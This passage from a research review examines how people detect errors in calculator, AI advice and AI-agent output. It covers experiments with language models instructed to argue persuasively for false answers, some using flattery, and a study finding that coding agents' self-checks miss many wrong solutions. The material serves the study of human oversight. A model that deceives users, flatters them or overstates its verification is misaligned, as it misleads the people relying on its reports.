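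The participants in this experiment wanted to reach a particular conclusion, whereas the manager in the first section of this report expected 5% growth. Wanting a result and expecting it often go together, but either can occur alone. An accountant who expects a loss but hopes for a profit would find a report of a profit both surprising and welcome. These experiments do not show whether the accountant would check that report more closely.

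Kunda (1990), a review of research on how motives affect reasoning, concludes that people who want an accurate answer think harder and pay closer attention, while people who want a particular answer choose the beliefs and strategies most likely to lead them to it. Yet neither the money that Speckmann and Unkelbach offered nor a prize in the calculator experiments made much difference, although Kunda's conclusion would imply that rewarding accuracy should improve checking.

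### Calculators that give wrong answers

Calculator users, like many AI users, hand over the work and see only the result. Researchers rigged calculators to give wrong answers long before AI assistants existed. Reys and colleagues (1984) did so in a project on teaching estimation, and Glasgow and Reys (1998) tested college students this way to find out how far numerate people defer to the calculator.

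In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) ran three studies with US undergraduates, who thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students solved six maths problems with an on-screen calculator and took a 28-question numeracy test. In Study 1, the calculator worked properly for 120 students, and for another 120 it added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth problems.

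The third problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The answer is 52, but the faulty calculator showed 60. The fifth asked what a student paid per credit hour if she paid $6,766 for four classes of three credit hours each. The answer is $563.83, but the calculator showed 648. Half of the students saw these problems as plain arithmetic, such as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?"

LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious of the calculator on a problem if the student retyped the whole calculation, which always gave the same wrong answer, or used the calculator but entered the correct answer instead of the one it showed. With a working calculator, under 2% of students retyped the age problem and none retyped the tuition problem, so false alarms were very rare. The measure misses students who had doubts but copied the number anyway. It also leaves out students who never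 used the calculator for that problem, who might have been the best at spotting the error.

In Study 2, the calculator added 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with a prize for good performance. Both studies also included a sign error and an answer that was too large by 3. The table gives the number of calculator users who showed suspicion.

| Problem and correct answer | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (prize) |
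|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age, 52 | Showed 60: 20 of 94 (21%) | Showed 114: 53 of 87 (61%) | Showed 114: 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Tuition per credit hour, 563.83 | Showed 648: 8 of 109 (7%) | Showed about 1,240: 16 of 110 (15%) | Showed about 1,240: 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, 63 | Not included | Showed −63: 42 of 72 (58%) | Showed −63: 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, 0.45 | Not included | Showed 3.45: 26 of 99 (26%) | Showed 3.45: 36 of 94 (38%) |

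At the end, students could write comments on the study. In Study 1, only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator mentioned any suspicion, compared with 47 of 120 in Study 2 and 54 of 122 in Study 3.

The 15% errors are plausible. Sixty is an ordinary age for a grandmother, and few people know offhand what a credit hour costs. Students could still have seen that 60 was wrong without doing the full subtraction, because 4 minus 2 is 2, so the answer must end in 2. LaCour and colleagues were surprised that so few students noticed.

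They tried larger errors in pilot tests with 61 people and found that adding 30%, 60% or 90% did not raise suspicion much, and that only adding 120% did. Even then, 34 of the 87 students who used the calculator for the age problem showed no suspicion of the answer 114. The previous section's arithmetic assumed a user who noticed 95% of gross errors, which looks optimistic by comparison.

#### Real-world wording

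But 114 is absurd only as an age. As the answer to a bare subtraction, it breaks no rule that most people would notice. In Study 2, the real-world wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. It also had a large effect in Study 3, but no significant effect in Study 1, where both wrong answers were believable. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion by itself. The increase came from students who saw it in a real-world problem.

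The tuition error may not have looked gross to most students either. At $1,240 per credit hour, 12 hours would have cost $14,880, more than twice what the student paid, but 94 of the 110 calculator users in Study 2 showed no suspicion. LaCour and colleagues think the division was harder than the subtraction. Students may also have had a much clearer idea of how long people live than of what a credit hour costs.

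#### Numeracy, delay and the prize

Students with higher numeracy were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. Each extra correct answer on the numeracy test raised the odds by roughly 22% in Study 1, 13% in Study 2 and 27% in Study 3. But these students used the calculator just as often as the others.

In Study 1, some students had to wait four seconds for each answer. LaCour and colleagues hoped the students would use the time to estimate it themselves, but the delay had no significant effect. The paper cites earlier research which found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it and rarely evaluate it afterwards.

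For Study 3, they promised $5 gift cards to 12 people drawn at random from the top 15% of performers. The students scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the earlier studies, 16.6 on average against 14.4, which suggests they tried harder. But overall they were not significantly more suspicious than the students in Study 2. Suspicion of the tuition figure doubled, while suspicion of the age and of the sign error fell. With so few problems, it is hard to tell whether the prize had any particular effect.

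Kunda's conclusion about accuracy can still be right. People who want to be accurate may think harder about whatever they are working on, but students who see no problem with 648 have no reason to work on it further.

#### Errors that break a rule

LaCour and colleagues expected students to notice errors that broke a basic rule more often than errors of size. The product of two negative numbers cannot be −63 because it must be positive, and half of 0.9 cannot be 3.45 because it must be less than 0.9. But students were no more suspicious of these answers overall than of the wrong age and the wrong tuition.

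Students who had become suspicious of the grandmother's age used the calculator as often for the later problems as those who had not.

In another Study 2 problem, most students' own expectation was wrong. They had to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked properly. By convention the square comes first, so the answer is negative, about −27.6. Only 7 of 120 students got it right. About 62% typed 5.25 × 5.25, and nearly all of them then gave a positive answer because they thought the two minus signs would cancel out. Another 18% typed −5.25 × −5.25 and accepted the positive result. A plausibility check could not have caught the mistake, because the calculator's answer agreed with the students' mistaken rule.

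### From calculators to AI

The calculator studies measured how often people noticed wrong answers when they had handed a task to a machine and saw only the result. The best predictor was whether the user had a clear idea of how large the answer should be. This should also apply to a figure in an AI's report, since the user checks it against the same knowledge, though the rates may differ.

A working calculator almost never makes a mistake, so it is sensible not to question it. By the arithmetic in the previous section, the rarer the errors, the stronger the signs should be before anyone rechecks. People who know that AI systems make mistakes may look harder, and experiments with a trusted device would then underestimate how much they notice. But trust in an AI could also make people notice fewer of its errors. In *When does source information help?* (2020), readers were more likely to rate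 a statement as true if it came from a competent source, and the effect was much larger for statements they were unsure about than for statements they knew to be true or false. If users see an AI as competent, its reputation will influence them most when they have the least knowledge to check its answers.

The students also saw one number at a time, in answer to a question they had just read. An AI's report may contain dozens of figures and claims, many of them mentioned in passing. The experiment by Brédart and Modolo suggests that people miss more errors in the parts of a sentence they are not focusing on, and the same is probably true of a long document. However, the faulty calculator gave the same wrong answer every time. An AI system may give a different answer when the user asks again, and the difference is a clue that something is wrong.

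The researchers chose the errors, so the results cannot show how often an AI's mistakes are plausible, like a grandmother aged 60, or implausible, like one aged 114. The students also had no reason to hope for a particular age or tuition total, so the calculator experiments leave open whether people more readily accept a machine's error when it gives them the answer they wanted.

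## Experiments with AI advice that agrees or disagrees with a first judgement

The students with faulty calculators gave only one answer, so the researchers could not tell what each of them had expected to see. Psychologists who study advice avoid this problem by having participants answer a question, see an advisor's answer and then answer again, often rating their confidence both times. The researchers can then compare how people respond to advice that agrees with their first answer and advice that doesn't.

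If the answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved someone:

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

People rarely change an answer that the advisor agrees with, and they have no reason to. To find out whether agreement distorts judgement, researchers therefore have to use other measures, such as how confident people become, how long they take and how much weight they give to wrong advice.

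### When the AI repeats a person's mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Hospitals use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may give a false negative. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

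The participants rated 20 images alone, then rated the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that made its own mistakes. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and much less accurately in the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation, where wrong AI advice strengthens a wrong judgement. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 percentage points from the truth, and analysed cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong. They separated cases where the AI's figure was close to the first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, from those where it was further away.

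| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate (78 cases) | AI further away (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the first estimate on the final one | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the AI's figure on the final one | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average weight on advice | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The first two rows come from a statistical model. In the first column, final estimates tended to be 0.6 points higher for each extra point in the AI's figure. The pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight when it was close to their own wrong estimate, and they were more confident in the result.

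The sample is small, and the two groups of cases differ in more than distance. Rosbach and colleagues kept cases in the first group only if the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred on the same side of the truth, but they set no such condition for the second group. It is also hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are close together, because a final estimate near one is near the other too. Nobody rated the images a second time without the AI, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between two attempts. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, although the researchers compared only the averages and did not test whether chance could explain the gap.

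Giving more weight to advice close to your own estimate can also be sensible, because a 40-point gap is more likely to mean that one of you has made a gross error. The pathologists may have been following a rule that works on most images but fails when they and the AI make the same mistake.

In half of the trials, participants had only ten seconds per image. Rosbach and colleagues expected this time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the average weight participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55, and the link weakened between the AI's distance from their first estimate and its distance from their final one. The researchers suggest that automation bias became dominant, with hurried participants accepting the AI's figure whether or not it matched their own view. But that link would weaken whenever people relied more on the AI in general, so the result doesn't show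 that time pressure protects anyone from false confirmation.

Rosbach and colleagues took their definition of false confirmation from a study by Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals used AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Rosbach and colleagues report that almost none of the physicians changed an incorrect diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and that such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

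The physicians in those cases were wrong before they saw the AI's advice, and many might have stayed wrong without it. The AI's agreement does harm when it makes an unsure doctor feel no need to ask a colleague or order another test. The pathologists could do neither, so the experiment could measure their extra confidence but not what it would have led them to skip.

### Agreement, confidence and speed

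Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked 81 people without medical training, most of them under 35, to read eight short patient descriptions and choose the most likely of three diagnoses for each. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and explained why. It recommended the participant's own choice in half of the cases and a different one in the other half, and the participant then chose again.

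| After the AI's recommendation | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Half of the participants' cases came with a human-sounding voice and half with a flat, mechanical one. The type of voice made no significant difference to any of these results, even though people rated the human-sounding one as warmer and more trustworthy.

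The small change in confidence after a disagreement is an average of two groups whose confidence moved in opposite directions. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, and people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that someone who treated agreeing and disagreeing advice equally would lose about as much confidence after a disagreement as they would gain after an agreement.

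People who switch to the AI's answer can rationally gain confidence from agreement without losing any after a disagreement. In the earlier example of two independent judges, the user should have gone from 70% sure to 95% if the AI agreed, and switched to the AI's answer with 79% confidence if it disagreed. The people who kept their diagnosis are harder to explain. They lost only about a third as much confidence as people gained from agreement, although they may have kept their answers because they distrusted the AI or were surer of those cases.

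The experiment did not measure false confirmation. The researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset and didn't score any diagnosis as correct. The experiment does show that an AI can make people considerably surer of a diagnosis just by repeating it.

People react similarly to advice from humans. In research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, advice close to a person's own estimate raised their confidence even when it hardly changed the estimate, and the effect was weaker the further the advice was from the estimate. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan, in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis of a patient described in writing, then saw an AI's recommendation on triage (how urgently to treat the patient). Participants found the recommendation more trustworthy, and were more likely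 to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues add that psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own view.

An expert's scepticism is useful if the expert is usually right. However, it also means that those best able to learn from a correct but surprising recommendation may be the least willing to accept it.

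### Judging an advisor by whether it agrees

Bashkirova and Krpan's participants judged single recommendations. Someone who uses the same AI every day also forms an opinion of the AI itself, perhaps based on how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments to test whether people judge advisors this way. The advisors were virtual humans, each with a face and a recorded voice.

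Pescetelli and Yeung showed participants two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which contained more. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants then heard an advisor's opinion and could change their answer or their confidence. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no such feedback.

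In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors made their mistakes independently of the participants. Some advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. The more accurate advisors influenced people more, even those who received no feedback. These advisors also agreed with people more often, so agreement was a useful cue to accuracy.

The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by controlling when each advisor agreed.

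| Advisor | Right overall | Agreed overall | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and agreeing | 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% |
| Accurate and disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% |
| Inaccurate and agreeing | 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Inaccurate and disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% |

The inaccurate but agreeing advisor was slightly more likely to agree with a wrong answer than with a right one, so participants should have become a little less confident whenever she agreed. The accurate but disagreeing advisor was the most useful of the four, because she usually objected when they were wrong.

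Participants without feedback rated the agreeing advisors as more trustworthy but did not significantly distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Those with feedback trusted accurate advisors much more, but still preferred advisors who agreed, even when the feedback tones could have shown them that two advisors were equally good. The effect on participants' answers was less clear. Even without feedback, accurate advisors influenced answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones, though agreement mattered more.

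Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give an advisor's agreement or disagreement more weight when they are surer of their own answer. An advisor who contradicts you when you are sure is probably wrong, whereas you learn little about the advisor when you are guessing. Because people tend to be surer when they are right, this method captures some information about accuracy that a simple count of agreements misses. It can even reveal that an advisor is better than the person judging them, which simple counting cannot do.

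The third experiment tested this explanation with 48 people and three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed equally often. The first tended to agree when the participant was right and confident, and the second when the participant was right but unsure. The third advisor's agreement did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, people trusted the first advisor most, significantly more than the third but not significantly more than the second. With feedback, they trusted the second most and the first least. The second advisor was more useful because agreement helps most when people are unsure.

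Many users judge AI by asking it about things they already know. Pescetelli and Yeung's results suggest that this is a reasonable way to spot a poor advisor as long as the user's confident beliefs are mostly right and the AI does not share their mistakes. If it does share them, users will tend to overrate it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more often with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not human-like.

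### A model that is always wrong

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors spoke one sentence at a time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with language models that could argue. Participants first answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again.

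The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, a reliable model always argued for the correct answer and an unreliable one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the model always contradicted the participant. The researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

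The table shows how often the model won in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown afterwards? | Fifth question | Model that had been right four times | Model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One the participant was unsure about | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One the participant was unsure about | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students in all) | Yes | One the participant had right and was very sure about | 67% | 21% |
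| 3 | No | One the participant had right and was very sure about | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, which also included a version without conversations, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which makes its comparison of the two conditions more trustworthy. With feedback, the students learned to distrust the unreliable model. Without it, they followed the model that had been wrong four times 48% of the time, and the one that had been right four times 38% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that people prefer an unreliable model.

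In the fifth conversation of that experiment, the model always argued for the wrong answer, even if it had been reliable until then. The students had started with the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average. The 67% who changed their answer after seeing the model be right four times therefore gave up a correct answer for a false one. Feedback taught people which model had been reliable, but the trust they gained made them easier to mislead when it stopped being reliable.

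People trusted the model to some extent before it had any record to judge. In Experiment 4, which recruited adults online, it persuaded people who disagreed with it in 83% of first conversations, while human participants given the same job did so in 50%. A good record then helped the model much more than it helped the humans. In the last conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues think the human advisors may have benefited less from a good record because they explained correct answers badly.

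#### When people resisted false answers

People resisted some false claims. Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from Experiments 1, 2 and 4. In these conversations, the model's record was unrelated to whether it was arguing for the truth. When a model contradicted someone, it won 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. The gap was larger when the person had been more confident: according to the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

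A plausibility check therefore worked, up to a point, for people with firm expectations. But when the students in these experiments were at least 90% confident, they were still wrong 45% of the time, although the researchers had chosen hard questions. Confident people were also less resistant to correct advice when they were wrong than to incorrect advice when they were right, which suggests that something besides confidence helped those who were right.

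That something seems to have emerged in conversation. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a single line with the model's answer instead of talking to it. The results below cover the first four questions for students who received no feedback and whose first answer the AI contradicted.

| | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One line, no explanation | 25% | 32% |
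| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The students who saw one line rejected most of the answers that contradicted them, but they rejected correct ones about as often as wrong ones. Their hit rate was no better than their false alarm rate, so whether they accepted an answer was no guide to whether it was correct. This was partly because the researchers had picked equal numbers of questions that each student had confidently got right and confidently got wrong. In conversation, the students accepted far more answers of both kinds, including almost half of the false ones, but they were somewhat more likely to accept a correct answer than a false one.

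Arguing back also occasionally made the models back down. They abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations in which it was false and in only one of 1,467 in which it was true, so a model that backed down was almost certainly wrong to begin with. But users can't rely on this signal, because GPT-5, the newer of the two models in the experiments, never backed down in 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 sometimes did.

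Participants' self-rated knowledge of the subject did not predict who would resist. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The models did better when they flattered people, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't tell whether it was the cause.

#### Noticing an error without trusting the model less

In the first four conversations, students who talked to the unreliable model without feedback were less likely to accept its false answers than other students were to accept true ones, but by the fifth they trusted it just as much. In Experiment 2, they even reported afterwards that it had said incorrect things more often than the reliable model had. Students who received feedback in Experiment 1 rated the unreliable model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded 61% of them.

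Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model is unreliable. A manager might likewise reject one odd figure in an AI agent's report and still accept the rest.

Differences in design may explain much of why the people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments learned about their advisors without feedback and these students did not. The students had been wrong on exactly half of the first four questions, and the model agreed with them on exactly half, so they could not use agreement or confidence to judge how good it was. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants were right about 70% of the time and met each advisor far more often, with 100 trials per advisor in the first experiment. Jones and colleagues also point out that their models could justify an implausible answer, which a recorded voice could not. Their result applies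 most directly to people who ask AI about subjects where their own beliefs don't help them judge the answer.

The models in these experiments had instructions to mislead, and the participants earned nothing extra for a right answer. Mistakes that an AI makes without such instructions may be easier or harder to catch, and people may try harder when a mistake would have consequences for them.

### Do people compare at all?

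The discussion so far assumes that people compare the AI's answer with their own, but many may instead adopt whatever the AI says. The results of Experiment 2 fit this explanation. When students without feedback were unsure about a question, they adopted the model's answer about nine times out of ten, regardless of its record or whether the answer was true. Rosbach and colleagues cite another example, in which experts labelling cells with AI help failed to reject a significant number of false labels that the researchers had planted.

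Other findings fit this explanation badly. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the surer people had been of their first answer, the harder they were to persuade, which could not happen if they ignored that answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants took more than twice as long to decide when the AI disagreed with them, which is consistent with a mismatch prompting closer scrutiny. But they may have spent some of the extra time choosing a new option, or been distracted, since they worked online without supervision.

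More time may help people reject incorrect AI advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people who had 10.

People may still be swayed by an AI's advice when a mismatch with their own judgement makes them doubt it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. The information supported several rankings, so there was no right answer. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its advice as less correct but moved further towards it. They also had more room to move, which may partly explain the larger shift.

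In the same experiment, the AI framed its arguments around some participants' backgrounds and values, while using the same evidence and recommending the same ranking. The share who reconsidered rose from 35% to about 59%, but these participants did not rate the advice as more correct or the AI as more trustworthy.

People probably do compare the AI's answer with their own, but the comparison probably has little effect when their own view is weak. This may be the usual case, since most people ask an AI a question because they don't know the answer. The experiments can't show how common it is, because they all make participants commit to a view before seeing the AI's. Someone who reads the AI's answer first may have no independent expectation to compare it with.

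In these experiments the AI also gives a short answer that is easy to compare with one's own: a percentage, a diagnosis or one of two options. The students who argued with a model for five minutes were still discussing a single question whose two possible answers they had already seen. Someone who receives a finished report or program from an AI agent has to decide which of its many parts to check, and a program may have a hidden fault in a part the user has no expectations about.

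## Watching people check finished work from AI

Several research teams have given finished analyses and programs from an AI, some of them faulty, to analysts and programmers, and recorded what the participants read, ran and skipped before judging the work.

### Analysts and an AI's data analysis

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by an AI. Each analyst received a question about a dataset, the AI's answer, its explanation, its code and the tables each step produced. In the scenario, an intern had used the AI and wasn't sure the answer was right. The analysts thought aloud as they worked.

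Eight of the ten analyses contained real errors made by AI. To find them, the researchers gave questions written by data scientists to GPT-4 and to Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code, and chose from the questions that both got wrong.

Gu and colleagues distinguish checking the procedure, to see what the AI did, from checking the data, to see whether it makes sense. In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts started with the procedure, though they usually glanced at the tables too. In 17 checks, they turned mainly to the data after noticing a possible problem. Suspicion was the usual reason for switching, as one would expect from selective scrutiny.

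Two analysts reacted differently to the same faulty analysis. The AI had to find the city with the most incoming flights and count each airline's flights there. It filtered the data in the wrong order and counted rows of bookings instead of distinct flights. A technology strategist who mostly used spreadsheets said that "2800 flights felt like a lot" for one day and checked what the AI had done. A software engineer with 15 years' experience doubted the result at first because the table showed too little. After working with the data and comparing it with the AI's explanation and code, the engineer decided the result "looked more or less correct".

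The engineer did check the output, so carelessness doesn't explain the miss. Part of the problem may be that the engineer used the AI's own account as the standard. This clearly happened to a program manager who was checking how many products customers had returned. The AI had counted units instead of distinct products. In what auditors would call a circular check, the manager used the AI's explanation and code to help work out what to expect from the data, found that the result matched, and accepted it.

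A finance manager checking a table of film and TV genres said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring at a glance. The manager raised no issue with the faulty table, where the percentages did add up to 100, but across languages within each genre instead of across genres within each language.

Gu and colleagues give no detection rate, but their appendix lists the steps of every check. The analysts raised an issue in 28 of the 39 checks on faulty analyses and in 6 of the 13 checks on correct ones. They therefore found the fault in at most 72% of those 39 checks, since some may have had the wrong issue in mind or dropped it later. In one of the checks on a correct analysis, the analyst quickly estimated in their head how many rows a combined table should have, saw a different number and began to doubt the correct answer.

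The analysts noticed some errors much more easily than others. The AI left the brand "Nivea Men" out of a list of top-rated Nivea products, and all four analysts who checked that list raised an issue. But three of the six who checked its answer for the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai raised none. The AI had compared the lowest single fare in each part of the day instead of the average fares, and its answer was an ordinary time of day with an ordinary-looking price. The analysts also noticed errors faster when the AI had listed its assumptions, such as that a column headed "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year.

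These analysts probably looked harder than they would have at work. The practice task contained a deliberate error to make them wary, and nearly everything after it was wrong too. But the data and the questions were new to them, so they had weaker expectations than someone who looks at the same sales figures every month.

### Programmers and a single line of code

Even small pieces of AI work can be hard to judge. An assertion is a line of code that states a property a program's result must have and raises an error if the result lacks it. Some researchers hope people will be able to check AI-written programs by reading a few assertions instead of all the code, which works only if people can tell correct assertions from wrong ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

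The programmers recognised only 49% of the wrong assertions (the hit rate) and mistook 26% of the correct ones for wrong (the false alarm rate). By the formula given earlier, a programmer's approval cuts the odds that an assertion is wrong by less than a third. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the worst case, the assertion was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. The assertion wrongly kept duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required the result [1, 1] instead of [1]. It was correct for lists without repeated numbers, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it said it was wrong.

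Programmers took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten developers think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 12 of the 50 judgements, the developers relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong, and 7 of those 12 were mistaken. The developers made 11 mistakes in total, so most involved intuition. But intuition may not have caused these mistakes, because people tend to fall back on it when a question is too hard to work out.

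Explanations written by the AI did not help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers more confident than having no comment, and less accurate than having a complete one. Neither programming experience nor experience with AI predicted who would do well.

### When users stop looking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed observations. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight students and four professionals, about times they had accepted its work without examining it.

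The users said they looked more closely when the stakes were high and less closely when they were in a hurry, bored or confident in the AI. The AI's repeated success made them check less. One described checking its work at first, then leaving it to work on its own after deciding it was doing a good job.

People using coding agents mostly judged the result they could see. One person would try a few functions and move on without reading the code, and another looked into the agent's work only when something failed to run. One student pointed out that a long exchange with the agent didn't show that the user was being careful, because the user could have typed only "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

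Some of this was deliberate. The same student called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards, when an output did not match what they expected. One trusted an AI until it cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

The interviewers asked for examples of careless acceptance, so the answers can't show how common it is. They do suggest that users rely on visible failures to know when to check. Dissanayake and colleagues designed an experiment to find out what happens when nothing visibly fails.

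### Code that works, code that fails, and code that only seems to work

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had an obvious fault and failed a set of required tests, and a comment explained what had gone wrong. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, which produced no error message and passed the required tests. The researchers planted all the faults.

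Participants could reread the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They could not move on until the required tests passed. The instructions told them that these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers had no usable result for one further task. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the faults that failed the tests, but give no repair rate for them. Participants presumably fixed nearly all of these faults, at least well enough to pass, since they couldn't continue otherwise. The researchers also don't report how often people doubted or altered correct code, so those who caught more defects may just have been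 more suspicious of everything.

The repair rate varied enormously with the defect.

| Task | Silent defect | What would reveal it | Repaired | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person checked in to two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
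| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a person's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | Tags that differ only in capitals | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
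| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure. The last defect is the same mistake that produced the invented 5.5% growth figure in the first section. That manager saw only a total, but these participants had a list of requirements that mentioned refunds, and three-quarters of them fixed the defect.

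#### Confidence after a miss

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they repaired and 4.12 for those they missed. Many participants then learned that solutions they had been sure of were wrong, but average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

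Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on the defects they repaired and 3.49 on those they missed. They also spent longer on the defects they repaired (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of that difference must be time spent fixing them. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither gave a reliable sign of whether someone was about to miss a defect.

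#### Why most of the checks could not have worked

Participants made at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, so only a few of the misses came from people who made no extra checks.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
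| Produced output that showed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

A test can reveal a fault only if the correct program and the faulty one give different results on it. Suppose a faulty billing program ignores refunds. If a member has one charge of $50 and one cancelled charge of $20, both programs give $50. If the member instead has a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the correct program gives $0 and the faulty one gives $50. Someone who reruns an example with no refund in it will get the right answer every time and won't find the fault.

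One participant noticed this problem in the tag-merging task. The supplied example had no tags that differed only in capitalization, so the participant made some up, and the code failed.

Others passed the problem back to the agent. One copied the instructions into the conversation and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can help, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests with the same misunderstanding. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how well ten command-line agents check their own work. The agents almost always ran some check. When a check reported an error, there usually was one, but the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions.

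#### Passed tests and expectations

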